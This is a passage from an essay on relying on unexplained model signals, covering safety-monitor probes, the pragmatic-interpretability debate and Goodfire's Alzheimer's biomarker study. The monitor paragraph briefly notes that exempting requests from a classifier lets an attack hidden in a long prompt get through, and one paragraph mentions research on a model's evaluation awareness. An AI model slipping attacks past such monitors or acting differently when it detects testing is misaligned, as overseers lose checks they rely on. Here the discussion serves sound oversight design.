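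In that situation, a developer can limit which decisions the signal is used for. Suppose the hospital had used the neural network only to admit patients whom doctors were about to send home, and never to send anyone home. The asthma pattern would then have done no harm, because doctors would have continued to put asthmatic patients in intensive care whatever the network predicted. The worst outcome would have been unnecessary admissions. These can also do harm, since hospitals are dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, but the hospital can count them.

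The same reasoning applies to a monitor. A probe that sends additional requests to a reviewer can waste the reviewer's time, but the requests it doesn't flag still get their usual checks. A probe that exempts requests from a slower classifier can let harmful ones through, as in the earlier example of an attack hidden in a long prompt. It is therefore much easier to justify using an unexplained signal to add a check than to remove one. The justification for adding one fails, however, if people relax their other checks because they trust the monitor.

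### Should usefulness be the test?

Interpretability researchers have a related dispute about their own methods. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. The executive summary recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and developing complex ones only when those fail.

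By July 2025, Nanda had told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he no longer hoped researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. He thought partial understanding could still help if other safety techniques filled the gaps. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk summary, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

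In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh objects that this standard rewards whatever beats the baseline on a metric, even if it produces no understanding. Yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding the network or to improving the metric, and argues that natural language autoencoders fail at both. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also objects, doubting that anyone can say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful. The commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before developing them.

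The heart trial partly supports the first objection. Suppressing irregular beats was a proxy task, and the drugs succeeded at it, so a team that judged them by that measure alone would have called them useful. But this is a reason to choose proxy tasks very close to the real outcome, not to give up measurement. The theory behind the drugs did not prevent the mistake, and a measurement, the count of deaths, exposed it.

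Yogesh also separates understanding from results too sharply. In Rudin's work on the electrical grid, better understanding led to better predictions. The evidence on natural language autoencoders is more mixed than Yogesh allows. They gave no advantage in predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, but they led Anthropic's researchers to suspect the faulty training examples behind one model's language switching. The commenter's point about breakthroughs is harder to test, because the benefits of basic research may appear long after any attempt to measure them. It is a reason to fund some research without a proxy task, but it doesn't help someone who must decide now whether to rely on a particular signal.

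### Turning a predictor into a hypothesis

A recent medical case shows what studying a model's internals can add to an accurate prediction. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA data, can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in a patient's blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes an attempt to find out how the model does this.

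Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA, so Goodfire expected the model to rely on methylation. Probes could read both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment from the model's activations. To find out which of these influenced the diagnosis, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

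The researchers then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors. They kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently across random resamplings of the training data, which came from 81 people. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with other kinds of measurement:

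| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Of the three, only fragment length clearly beat guessing by itself. But the intervals are too wide, and overlap too much, to show that it predicts better than methylation. The final classifier scored only 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, so the length model was not simply detecting any brain disease.

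The result also does not show that Alzheimer's changes the length of DNA fragments. Goodfire acknowledges that length might instead vary with some confound, and differences in how the samples were collected or sequenced are an obvious candidate. The race cue in X-rays raised the same doubt, but here researchers know what to measure. They can compare fragment lengths in many more patients, process samples from patients and healthy people the same way, and look for a biological cause in the laboratory. None of these tests requires access to Pleiades, and any of them could prove the idea wrong. Goodfire reports that validation in larger groups of patients is under way.
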